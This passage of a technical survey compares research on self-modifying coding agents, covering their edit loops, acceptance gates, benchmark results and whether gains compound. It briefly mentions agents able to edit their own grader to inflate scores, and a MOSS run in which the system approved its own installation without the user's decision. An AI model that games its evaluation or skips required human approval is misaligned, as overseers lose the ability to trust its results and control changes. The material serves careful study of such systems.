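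**Storing the child.** A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children met this condition, and the program discarded the others. The low bar mattered for the final result. The best agent's ancestors include two, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents, and SICA's rule would have abandoned both.

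### What eighty iterations produced

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents wrote an editor that can show a range of lines and replace a given string, as SICA did from a similar starting point. They also added ways to manage long inputs, a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has another model pick the best, and a record of earlier attempts to use in later ones.

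Some of these additions raise the score by using more computation. Making several attempts and judging them takes more computation than making one, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents were more expensive to run than the first one. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench therefore comes from both better design and extra computation, and the headline figures don't separate the two.

The Polyglot run also gives an idea of how much selection inflates such scores. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). The gain was therefore 24 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figures come from the tasks that guided the search, so they may be too high for the same reason.

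Zhang and colleagues then tried the evolved agents with other models. The SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%, which is good evidence that the edits were not specific to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, transferred much less well, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. These gains of about one point suggest that the scaffold made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share, though Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of generality.

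### Making the instructions editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, but a prompt for o1, which people wrote for coding agents, largely determines what it works on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, identifies this fixed prompt as the system's bottleneck. The prompt does little harm in coding, because solving the tasks and editing oneself require similar skills. If the task were writing poems, getting better at it would not necessarily make the agent better at finding faults in its own code.

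A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent itself. Both parts start out very simple. The task agent makes a single call to the model. The meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and it receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations, the number of iterations left and an instruction to change any part of the codebase. It works out what to change itself, without a separate diagnosis by o1. Any version can also rewrite the code and prompts that the next version will use to make its changes. In the experiments, the agents added a memory that persists from one version to the next and code that tracks performance over time.

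The rest of the loop, including the archive and the weighted choice of parents, comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main experiments, the agents can't edit the selection rule, the evaluation procedure or the model's weights, although Zhang and colleagues did preliminary work on letting them change the selection rule.

With editable instructions, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% across five runs of 80 iterations. This was close to the earlier system's result but no better, as one would expect if the fixed prompt was already adequate for coding.

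Two other tasks were further from programming. In one, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move. After 100 iterations, the hyperagents' median scores on test tasks were 0.71 for paper review and 0.372 for robotics. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both, since its prompt still contained instructions for improving a coding agent.

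The starting score in paper review was also 0.0, which exaggerates the progress. The first agent failed because it didn't put its answers in the required format, and tossing a coin would get about half of them right. An existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.63, is a better comparison.

A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had rewritten for each task scored 0.59 and 0.348, and neither score differed from the hyperagents' by a statistically significant amount. The experiment therefore shows that agents can write instructions for themselves about as good as the ones people write for them, though not that they can write better ones. They did this without anyone adapting the system to a new field, which would save a good deal of work if the result holds for other tasks.

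### Smaller edits and a stricter gate

While Hyperagents gives the agent more to edit, *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, restricts it to a fixed set of items in one configuration file. These include the instructions for starting work, checking results and recovering from errors, the list of sub-agents, and a policy for stepping in when a run goes on too long. *Self-Harness* keeps a single current version, which changes when an edit passes, rather than an archive of alternatives to branch from.

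Each round begins with failure mining. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the evaluation system records three things about each failure: why the test rejected the result, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind it. Only failures that match on all three go in the same group. For example, two runs may both time out, one because the agent kept repeating a failed command and the other because it started a long download, so they need different fixes. Grouping also keeps the agent from writing a rule in response to a one-off mistake.

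The same model, running inside the current scaffold, then proposes several edits. It receives the largest groups of failures, a list of the editable items, examples of behaviour to preserve, and summaries of earlier attempts. Each edit must address one kind of failure and change as little as possible. This is self-modification because the model is editing the scaffold it runs in, but it cannot change the tests or the way failures are grouped.

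Finally, each edit faces a regression test, a check that nothing which used to work has stopped working. The tasks fall into two sets, and the proposer receives the failures from only one of them. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of tasks solved in each set, the gate accepts an edit when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

An edit that solves ten more tasks in one set but one fewer in the other fails. If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them.

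Zhang and colleagues ran the method with three models on three benchmarks: command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0), bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) and work across several everyday apps (AppWorld). The table gives the success rates on the second set of tasks, whose failures the proposer never received.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
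| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call this second set "held-out", but the gate uses its scores to decide which edits to keep, so it is a validation set, not a held-out test. The gate also blocks any edit that lowers either score, which makes the consistent improvement less impressive than it appears. The size of the gains is more informative. Some are large, such as GLM-5's 37 points on AppWorld, but the same model's gain on SWE-bench was one more success in 66 attempts.

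The gate can also pass an edit that has no effect, because chance alone can raise one score without lowering the other. If the noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score and is independent between the two sets, this will happen at least about a quarter of the time. With several proposals per round, some useless instructions will probably get in. Each would do little damage, but together they would make the prompt longer and harder to follow.

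The accepted edits were specific to each model. MiniMax M2.5 often ended a run without producing the required file, so its new instructions are to create a first version early. After 50 tool messages, its scaffold also inserts a warning to stop repeating a failed approach. In one run, Qwen3.5 struggled to edit a script and eventually deleted it, which guaranteed failure. After a tool error, its new scaffold reminds the model to create any missing file. On the same task, the agent then rebuilt the script and tested it.

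Most of these edits are written instructions, yet in Shah and Kathrotia's bug-fixing experiment, adding a file of written rules did not help at all. Self-Harness may do better because its gate drops rules that don't raise the score and its scaffold delivers some of the instructions when something has gone wrong. Qwen3.5, the weakest of the three models at the start, also improved its own scaffold, which is encouraging because GPT-3.5 so often failed to do this in STOP. But the models are years apart, so the improvement may be due as much to newer models as to the small edits and the gate.

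### What each system can edit

Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Harness as a study of limited edits under fixed benchmarks, and say that riskier changes would need a stronger test for accepting them than a success rate. All the model-based systems rely on people to choose the tasks and define success. Shah and Kathrotia recommend making it a firm rule that people define success, with the grading code and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, since an agent that can edit its grader can raise its score without improving. Robeyns and colleagues, by contrast, defined two of SICA's four coding benchmarks inside the agent's own codebase. The Gödel machine in theory does not need such a rule, because it has to prove that a change is beneficial before making it.

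| System | What it may edit | What it may not edit | What a change must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software, including the proof searcher | The hardware, the clock and the incoming data | A proof that changing now is better than waiting |
| STOP | The improver program | The model, the tasks and their scoring functions | The best meta-utility among the candidates |
| SICA | The agent's codebase, including its tools, sub-agents and overseer | The model and the loop that picks the best version | No minimum score, but only the best version so far makes the next edit |
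| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own repository | The model, the diagnosis prompt, the archive, the choice of parents and the benchmark | The code runs and can still edit a codebase |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent, including how it decides what to change | The model, the choice of parents and the evaluation | Staged tests, whose scores affect the chance of being chosen as a parent |
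| Self-Harness | Listed items in one configuration file | The model, the grouping of failures, the gate and the evaluator | No loss on either set of tasks and a gain on at least one |

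## How does an agent change itself while it is working?

With run-time self-modification, the first real test of a change is the agent's next step, often in the middle of a task. How much can go wrong depends on which part of the agent changes:

- The agent can write a new tool, such as a script that searches files. Nothing else changes, and the model can ignore a tool that turns out badly.
- The agent can edit text that goes into the model's input, such as its prompt, its memory or its skills (written instructions for particular kinds of task). This can affect everything the agent does afterwards, but only as far as the model follows the text.
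- The agent can replace the code of the program that runs it. The new code applies whatever the model does, and a mistake in it can stop the agent altogether.

The bug-fixing agent in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment could change itself during a run by writing a search script, adding "run the tests before you finish" to its instructions, or replacing `verify.py`. A tool may disappear when the task ends, while a sentence in a memory file can influence the agent for years.

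### Writing tools during a task

Live-SWE-agent, from November 2025, changes only its tools. It starts as mini-SWE-agent, which can only run shell commands. Xia and colleagues got it to write tools by changing two pieces of text. The first is the opening prompt, which contains instructions for writing a tool as a Python script, a request for at least a simple editing tool, and a note that a tool only needs to help with the current task. The second is the message that returns each command's output, which also contains a request to review the steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help. If the output is very long, the message suggests a tool for viewing fewer lines instead.

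Many of the scripts improve on standard commands. For example, the usual shell command for replacing text reports success even if it never found the text, so the model may treat a bug as fixed when the file hasn't changed. The agent's own editing tool prints a warning when this happens. Other scripts suit a single problem. While working on software for a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script that prints the catalogue's binary record files in readable form. Xia and colleagues argue that the agent should write tools during the task because the need for such a script is not obvious at the start.

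The fairest comparison is with mini-SWE-agent running on the same model. The table gives the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% ($0.04) | 63.0% ($0.05) |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) |

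The four gains range from 16 to 24 more tasks solved. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so any one gain could be partly luck, but four gains in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. Live-SWE-agent also needs no search beforehand, and on a smaller set of 60 tasks it outscored several agents that had gone through one.

The reminder after each step seems to matter more than the permission to write tools. On 50 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without tool writing, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% with the reminder as well. The number of tools per task hardly changed (2.9 with only the opening instructions and 3.3 with the reminder), so the reminder may have led to better-timed or more specific tools. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample is small and the total gain of 14 points is about three times the gain on the full benchmark.

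The method also needs a capable model. GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks, because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. The prompt pushes every model to write tools, including models that would do better without them.

Xia and colleagues write that they discard each evolved agent once its task is over, and they leave saving useful tools for later tasks to future work. The loop that runs the agent doesn't change either, so Live-SWE-agent starts every task the same way. A tool could survive only by accident, if the agent saved it in the project's folder, because the command that submits the finished work collects every new file there and would include the tool in the bug fix. The tools in the agent's published examples are in a temporary folder outside the project.

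### Editing the text that the model reads

Changes to prompts and memory can carry over from one task to the next. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 417 AppWorld tasks. One agent, running on GPT-5.4, kept a Python session open across all the tasks and handed them out in batches to sub-agents running on the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. After each batch, it received the test results, read the parts of the sub-agents' records that it needed, and rewrote the sub-agents' prompts and tools for the next batch.

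The sub-agents solved an average of 74.2% of the tasks over six runs. The same small model working on each task separately, with nothing carried over, solved 67.5%. *Agentic Context Engineering*, a specialised system that adds lessons to a prompt after each task, came closer at 69.9%, with standard errors of one to two points. Compared with separate work, the total cost rose from about $10 to $21, nearly all of it for the supervising agent.

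By the definitions used so far, the supervising agent is a separate improver, because it rewrites its sub-agents' instructions, not its own. It also received the correct outcome of every task, which an agent doing ordinary work rarely gets. The improved prompts and tools are variables in the Python session, so they last for the whole sequence but are lost when the session ends unless someone saves them.

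OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to its documentation, each agent has a workspace, a folder that serves as the working directory for all its tools. The workspace also holds the files that the program inserts into the model's input at the start of a session, including `AGENTS.md`, which contains operating instructions and notes. Because these files are in its workspace, the agent can use its file-editing tools to rewrite its own instructions, and the changes apply in later sessions.

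The files remain until someone changes them. The documentation recommends treating the workspace as the assistant's memory and keeping it in git, which records the history of changes to files. Bau Lab, a research group that runs several of these assistants, describes them on its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* as installing tools they need, fixing bugs and documenting what they learn. Without measurements, this description doesn't establish whether the agents do better work after months of such notes.

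### Replacing the code of a running program

Gödel Agent can rewrite its own code while it runs, including the code that does the rewriting. It uses a Python technique called monkey patching. In Python, a function's name is a label that points to code in memory, and a running program can point the label at different code. The next call to the function runs the new version.

A program that runs one long loop would gain little from this, because the loop would carry on with its old code. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote the main function so that it ends each step by calling itself. Every step looks up the function's name again, so if the agent has just replaced the function, the next step runs the replacement. At each step the model chooses from four basic actions:

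- `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code from memory.
- `interact` runs the task-solving function on a set of validation tasks and returns the score.
- `self_update` replaces a piece of code, which may belong to the task-solving function or to the improvement procedure.
- `continue_improve` begins the next step.

One of the agent's edits changed how it solved the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. The original `solver` function sent the puzzle to a language model and returned the reply. After six failed attempts to improve this approach, the agent replaced the function with code that solved every puzzle without calling a model. The new code picks two of the numbers, replaces them with the result of one operation, and repeats this until a single number is left. If that number isn't 24, it tries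 the next combination. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it finds 1 + 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24.

The edit shows how freely the agent can change its approach, but an external optimizer could have written the same function, since Meta Agent Search also lets its designer write any Python program. Only self-modification lets an agent edit its own improvement procedure. In other runs on the same game, Gödel Agent gave itself more detailed error reports, better logs and a way to run evaluations in parallel. Yin and colleagues describe these edits but do not measure whether they improved later edits.

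Model-written code often contains mistakes, and here a mistake affects the running program. If an action causes an error, the program cancels the remaining actions in that step and passes the error message to the next step, where the model can try a repair. On a benchmark of mathematics problems in several languages, the full agent scored 64.2%, compared with 49.4% without this error handling. The program does not automatically reject an edit that runs properly but makes the agent worse. The prompt only includes advice to restore the original state if a bug persists, or to try another method if the score doesn't improve.

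In 100 trials on the same benchmark, performance fell temporarily in 92, and 14 ended below the starting point. Another 4 crashed, typically because the agent had broken the function that makes the edits and could no longer repair anything. Yin and colleagues regard these figures as a sign of robustness, and most runs did recover, but on live work users would have received the answers given while performance was down.

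In the 2024 benchmark comparison, GPT-4o made the edits for GPT-3.5, and the figures for Meta Agent Search came from Hu and colleagues' paper.

| Benchmark | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Mathematics | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Science | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Only the difference in mathematics is larger than the margin of error. Gödel Agent was much cheaper, at about $15 for a full run on the four benchmarks compared with $300. In a version without restrictions, its mathematics score rose to 90.6%, mainly because it started calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. That gain is useful in practice but is little evidence of how well the agent can redesign itself.

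The patches exist only in the program's memory, so they are lost when the process ends unless someone saves the code. Although the agent modifies itself at run time, the benchmark scores measure only its final version. Yin and colleagues let the agent modify itself on validation tasks for up to 30 steps, then tested that version.

### Revising the scaffold without the answers

Gödel Agent needs a score for each version of itself, and most real work comes without one. Test-Time Harness Evolution, from July 2026, tries to manage with the evidence that the work itself produces. Nie and colleagues give it tasks in batches, usually of ten, and each batch goes through the same procedure:

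1. The current scaffold attempts every task in the batch, and the program records the model calls, tool outputs and errors.
2. Three proposers, all coding agents, each revise their own copy of the scaffold. One makes careful repairs, one explores new approaches and one takes an adversarial role.
3. The new versions attempt the batch, and the proposers revise them again, for three rounds in all.
4. A judge compares the three final versions and chooses one. Its answers become the answers for the batch, and it becomes the starting scaffold for the next batch.

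The proposers and the judge receive the records and some partial checks instead of the correct answers. These checks include whether the output runs and has the right form, whether it passes any public tests, and whether a description written from the output alone matches the original question.

The largest gain was on BIRD, a benchmark in which the model turns a question into a database query. One evolved scaffold first looks up how the database spells the relevant values, because a query for "paris" may find nothing if the database has "Paris". It also works out how many columns the answer should have. If a query fails, the scaffold sends the model a message about that specific fault and tries again, up to six times in total. Over three runs, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 48.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Extra attempts alone don't explain this, since running the original scaffold ten times and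 voting on the result scored only 16%. However, that comparison leaves out the computation used by the proposers and the judge.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nie and colleagues built the BIRD set from 50 questions that the original scaffold had repeatedly got wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement because there were few correct answers to spoil. A better guide is probably the result on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which were not selected this way. The success rate there rose from 55.1% to 67.8%.

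A formula in the same paper helps to explain why the selection matters. It applies to a common type of edit, a rule that reacts to a warning sign in the record, such as an empty result, by trying a repair. Let m be the share of tasks on which the rule fires, π the share of those where the original answer was wrong, r the share of these wrong answers that the repair corrects, and u the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

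m · [π · r − (1 − π) · u],

give or take ε, the share of tasks where the edit changes the result even though the rule didn't fire.

Suppose an agent adds a rule to itself that fires on 40% of tasks, corrects half of the wrong answers it touches and spoils a fifth of the right ones. If 75% of the answers it touches are wrong, accuracy rises by 13 percentage points. If only 25% are wrong, accuracy falls by one point. The same rule can therefore help on hard questions and do harm on ordinary work, where most answers are already right. Without the correct answers, nobody can calculate during the run what share of the touched answers are wrong, or what shares the rule corrects and spoils.

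The judge has the same difficulty. In one BIRD run, the versions it chose answered 25 of the 50 questions correctly, while choosing the best final version for each batch would have given 32. The judge sometimes chose a version whose queries ran without errors but returned extra columns or the wrong level of detail. Better versions were already available, so better proposals would not solve this problem.

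The chosen scaffold is kept as source code and carried over to the next batch. Carrying the changes over gave 50% on BIRD, compared with 44% when every batch started from the original scaffold, but the difference is three questions in a single run, so it is unclear how much this adds. The evidence is better that the changes help on tasks other than the ones that prompted them. A scaffold evolved on 30 questions about three databases, and then frozen, answered 10 of 20 questions about four other databases, while the original answered 2.

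The method also requires tasks that an agent can safely repeat, because each batch may go through ten attempts before the judge commits to an answer. Repeating a query that only reads data is harmless, but an assistant can't send ten versions of an email and then choose the best one. For such office tasks, Nie and colleagues used simulated services.

### Rewriting the source code of a deployed agent

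An assistant like OpenClaw handles real people's messages, so it can't replay its work in public, and it has no benchmark score to improve. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for rewriting such an agent's source code after deployment, using OpenClaw as the test case.

Cai and colleagues argue that adding notes to an agent's memory can't fix faults in its code, such as sending a message to the wrong place or mixing up the state of two conversations. They also argue that code edits hold up better over time. The model has to reread a written rule on every turn and then follow it, and it follows each rule less reliably as notes pile up over weeks of use. A code edit takes effect however long the notes become.

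The argument is plausible, and Shah and Kathrotia's results with written rules support it. But MOSS includes no experiment on ageing, such as running the two kinds of edit side by side for weeks. Code edits can also age in a way that notes do not, since a change to OpenClaw's source may conflict with the project's next official release.

In MOSS, a rewrite begins with a batch of failures, which come from regular scans of recent conversations for weak passages and from answers the user flags as unsatisfactory. An external coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, then finds the cause, plans a fix and writes it. MOSS controls only the order of the stages and the decision to stop, and the edits don't change either. So although Cai and colleagues call the process self-rewriting, the improver is separate from the agent it improves.

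Four safeguards stand between an edit and the user:

- The coding agent reviews the plan before anyone writes code, and reviews the code before the system builds it.
- The new version attempts the failed tasks several times in trial containers, isolated copies of the program that have no access to the user's data.
- The system installs the new version only after the user agrees.
- For 90 seconds after installation, the system checks that the new version is running properly, and it restores the previous version if the checks fail.

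The trials cover only the tasks that went wrong, so they can't detect damage to tasks that used to go well. The regression test in Self-Harness is meant to catch that damage. The checks after installation show that the program is running, but they don't show whether its answers are good. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a version can pass its trials and still do worse in live use.

The evidence for MOSS is a single cycle on four benchmark tasks: an audit of support tickets and a check on failed restocking orders, each in Chinese and English. The agent, running on DeepSeek V3.2, had been combining several lookups in one shell command and then confusing the merged results. The fix added 177 lines that block such commands and insert a hint when a result covers several items. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

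The experiment shows little more than that the whole process can run from start to finish on a large program. It measured the fix on the same four tasks that had prompted it, with no held-out test. The system also approved its own installation automatically, skipping the user's decision. Only one task, the English restocking check, passed the benchmark's threshold of 0.75 in all three attempts. Its score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, while the score for the Chinese version rose from 0.22 to 0.46. A repair to the program's logic should help both about equally, so some of the difference probably comes from the model or from chance.

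Half of the fix, the hint, is text that the model has to read and follow, which is the kind of dependence on the model that Cai and colleagues object to. The hint is still likely to work better than a line in a memory file, because the code inserts it when it is relevant. But the sharp contrast between code that always works and text that may not applies only to the block on combined commands.

The rewritten program stays in use until another version replaces it. Conversations, memory, passwords and settings are stored separately, and the new version uses them unchanged, so the assistant stays familiar to its user. Any notes the agent wrote to work around the old fault also stay in its memory after the fault is gone.

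## Do gains compound when the improver also improves?

An agent that rewrites its own code may get better at rewriting code, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. An external optimizer can't benefit in this way because it doesn't change its own code. This is the main theoretical advantage of self-modification, and it is hard to test.

A rising score is not enough evidence. Suppose an improver that never changes adds a points per round. Later changes build on earlier ones, so the gains accumulate, and after n rounds they total a·n. Now suppose that each round also makes the improver better by a proportion r, so that round k (counting from zero) adds

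a(1 + r)^k.

The gains then compound, and after n rounds they total a[(1 + r)^n − 1]/r. If r is negative, each round adds less than the one before, and the total never passes a/|r|. The table gives the totals for a = 1.

| Rounds | Fixed improver (r = 0) | Compounding (r = 5%) | Shrinking (r = −10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 33.1 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 66.4 | 9.6 |

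The score rises in every column. After ten rounds compounding is ahead by only 2.6 points, a gap that a benchmark of a hundred tasks can't reliably detect. A gain per round that keeps growing would distinguish compounding.

An improver that is getting better could still show shrinking gains near the top of a benchmark, because scores stop at 100% and the last points are usually harder to gain than the first. A cleaner test is to take the improver from an early and a late point in a run, give both the same starting agent and the same number of attempts, and compare the results. If the later improver does better in one such comparison, it may still have improved only once, say by acquiring a decent file editor, and stayed the same afterwards. The agent's gains would then come at a faster but constant rate, without compounding.

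### Freezing the improver

The usual experiment runs a self-modifying system twice, once as designed and once with the first improver making every edit. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In their control, new agents still join the archive and serve as starting points, but the original agent writes every modification, so later agents never use their better tools to make edits. The full system beat this control on both SWE-bench and Polyglot.

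Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement enables continued progress. Their result is good evidence that the improver became better than its crude starting point, but a single upgrade would explain it as well as compounding would. One of the agents' improvements, for example, was a proper file editor, which an engineer building an external optimizer would have included from the start.

Hyperagents allow a sharper test because they separate the part that edits (the meta agent) from the part that solves tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times for 100 iterations and report median scores on test tasks. On predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the full system scored 0.710 and the version with a frozen meta agent scored 0.0. On writing reward functions for a simulated robot, the full system scored 0.372 and the frozen version scored 0.213.

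The paper-review gap is real but much less dramatic than it looks, because one formatting fix accounts for most of the distance between 0.0 and 0.710. The first agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and any agent that fixes this will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The evaluation rules also penalized a weak improver twice, since an agent that failed a short preliminary test in either field received zero for all the remaining tasks in both.

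This problem affects the robotics scores less, since the first agent scored 0.060 and sometimes produced a working reward function. The task was to make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always taught it to jump, which works better than standing tall. The 95% intervals, 0.355 to 0.436 for the full system and 0.180 to 0.348 for the frozen one, narrowly miss overlapping. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.05 for both fields from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. If each pair is one run of each method, five pairs can't give an exact two-sided p-value below 0.0625, so the test was presumably one-sided or approximate.

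The frozen meta agent was also a weak baseline because it kept its original basic tools and instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's performance did not differ significantly from the hyperagents' once people had rewritten its instructions for each field. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed that an agent that can improve its own improver outperforms one with a fixed, basic improver, but they did not show that it outperforms one that starts with a good improver.

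Editing the improver also adds a risk, because a bad edit to it can spoil later edits. Zhang and colleagues tested a version without the archive, in which each new hyperagent replaced its predecessor whether or not it was better. The median score fell to 0.0 on paper review and 0.116 on robotics, where it was below the frozen improver's score. The same problem appeared with GPT-3.5 in STOP, where damaged improvers went on to rewrite themselves. In the formula, r can turn negative because of the improver's own mistakes, and keeping old versions limits the damage.

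### Measuring the improver on its own

The hyperagent experiments include a direct measure of an improver's skill, improvement@k (imp@k for short). Take a meta agent M, a task agent A and a number of attempts k. M produces up to k new task agents, starting from A and its descendants, but M itself stays frozen. The best of them on validation tasks is A*, and

imp@k = test score of A* − test score of A.

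Because M can't change during the test, imp@k measures how much that particular improver can achieve in k attempts. Testing whether gains compound requires comparing imp@k for an early M with imp@k for a later one.

Zhang and colleagues used k = 50 and a field new to the agents, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must predict the grade a human expert gave. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robotics, choosing those whose descendants had improved the most and giving less weight to distant descendants. They then tested which part of the hyperagents mattered.

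| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The meta agent held almost all of the experience from the earlier runs, and that experience was useful in a third field. This is the best evidence so far that a self-modifying system can learn something general about improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine with hand-adapted instructions scored 0.0 on the same test. Its agents had become good at paper review and robotics, but no better at improving agents for a new task.

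The transferred meta agents had written themselves a log comparing the average scores of recent and earlier versions, and a memory for conclusions. One stored note lists version 55 as the most accurate on paper review (63%) but too prone to reject papers, and version 64 as more balanced at 61%, with a suggestion to combine the two. According to a later note, version 66 had fallen to 52% because the previous change overcorrected. These are sensible working habits, but none depends on self-modification. Lee and colleagues, for instance, gave their fixed designer a full record of earlier attempts by hand.

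The output format also complicates these scores. The starting task agent again scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format accounts for a large part of any improvement. The very wide interval for the task agent alone suggests that some runs fixed it and others never did. An improver that had already learned to check its output format in paper review would have a big advantage here, but it could gain that advantage only once.

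A longer experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system, with an editable meta agent, for 200 iterations on the grading task. It reached 0.640 when it started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that is not statistically significant. If the gains compounded, starting with a better improver should have widened the gap over time, but the system that started from scratch nearly caught up.

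Zhang and colleagues fairly object that progress gets harder at higher scores, since ProofAutoGrader, a hand-built grader, scored only 0.670. A compounding system that had hit a ceiling would show the same pattern. When they started from ProofAutoGrader instead, 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601, a worthwhile gain but a small one for so many iterations. They write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, although one of their headings calls the self-improvements "compounding".

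### Learning from the record of earlier edits

The self-modifying systems described so far learn mostly from failed tasks. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent learns from editing itself. The agent, adapted from the first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine, receives a copy of its own code and complete records of two previous editing sessions, including the reasoning, the commands and what went wrong. It edits the copy and checks that it works, and the copy then carries out the next session. The agent gets no benchmark tasks or scores during the search.

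Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations, and each reads the other's latest record. One line has instructions to add missing capabilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something fails. In the sixth generation of one run, the first line wrote a text-search tool with a limit on output length, and the second wrote a tool for reading long session records. In the seventh, each adopted the other's tool. Agents using the record reader found that several short excerpts could still add up to an oversized reply, so in the eighth both lines added limits on total reply length.

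A tool for reading records helps an agent make its next change, which is what compounding ought to look like. The agents never used the record reader on ordinary benchmark tasks, but they used the text search on 8.6% of those tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 23.6% with DeepSeek's V4 models.

To test whether it mattered that the editor also improved, Yang and colleagues ran the search again with the original agent doing all the editing. Edited code still carried over from one generation to the next, and the editor still read the latest records, so only the editor's skill stayed fixed. In another version, the agents edited themselves but couldn't read earlier records. The table shows how many of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks the final agent of each line solved.

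| | GPT, first line | GPT, second line | DeepSeek, first line | DeepSeek, second line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 90 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| No records of earlier sessions | 90 | 88 | 99 | 102 |
| Original agent does all the editing | 88 | 91 | 99 | 102 |
| Full SelfSearch | 93 | 90 | 104 | 104 |

Averaged over the two lines, freezing the improver costs 1.7 percentage points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. The standard error of a success rate near 85% on 120 tasks is

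√(0.85 × 0.15 / 120) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points, so both differences are smaller than one standard error of a single score. Because every version attempts the same 120 tasks, some of the noise cancels in a comparison. But reusing the tasks also means that the two lines don't count as independent evidence, since a quirk in the choice of tasks affects both. With GPT, the whole difference comes to four extra successes in 240 attempts, and the frozen editor did slightly better in the second line.

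The differences are consistent with the idea that improving the improver helps, but they don't establish it. Yang and colleagues ran one search per condition, so they can't estimate how much two identical searches would differ, and they call for independent repeats. They also scored only the final generation, so we can't tell whether the tenth generation gained more than the second. They saved every version, however, and could still measure this.

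SelfSearch has a stronger claim on cost. Producing both lines with DeepSeek cost $4.03 in total, while searches that scored their candidates on ten SWE-bench tasks cost $7.90 to $8.59, depending on the method. On 110 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both lines matched or beat those searches. On a second benchmark covering other programming languages, only one line did as well as the best of those searches.

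### Eight days of AIDE²

AIDE² uses a fixed improver, Weco's hand-built research agent, to do all the rewriting, so its main run can show that gains accumulate but not that they compound. That run is still the most closely documented of its kind, and the team also tested compounding separately.

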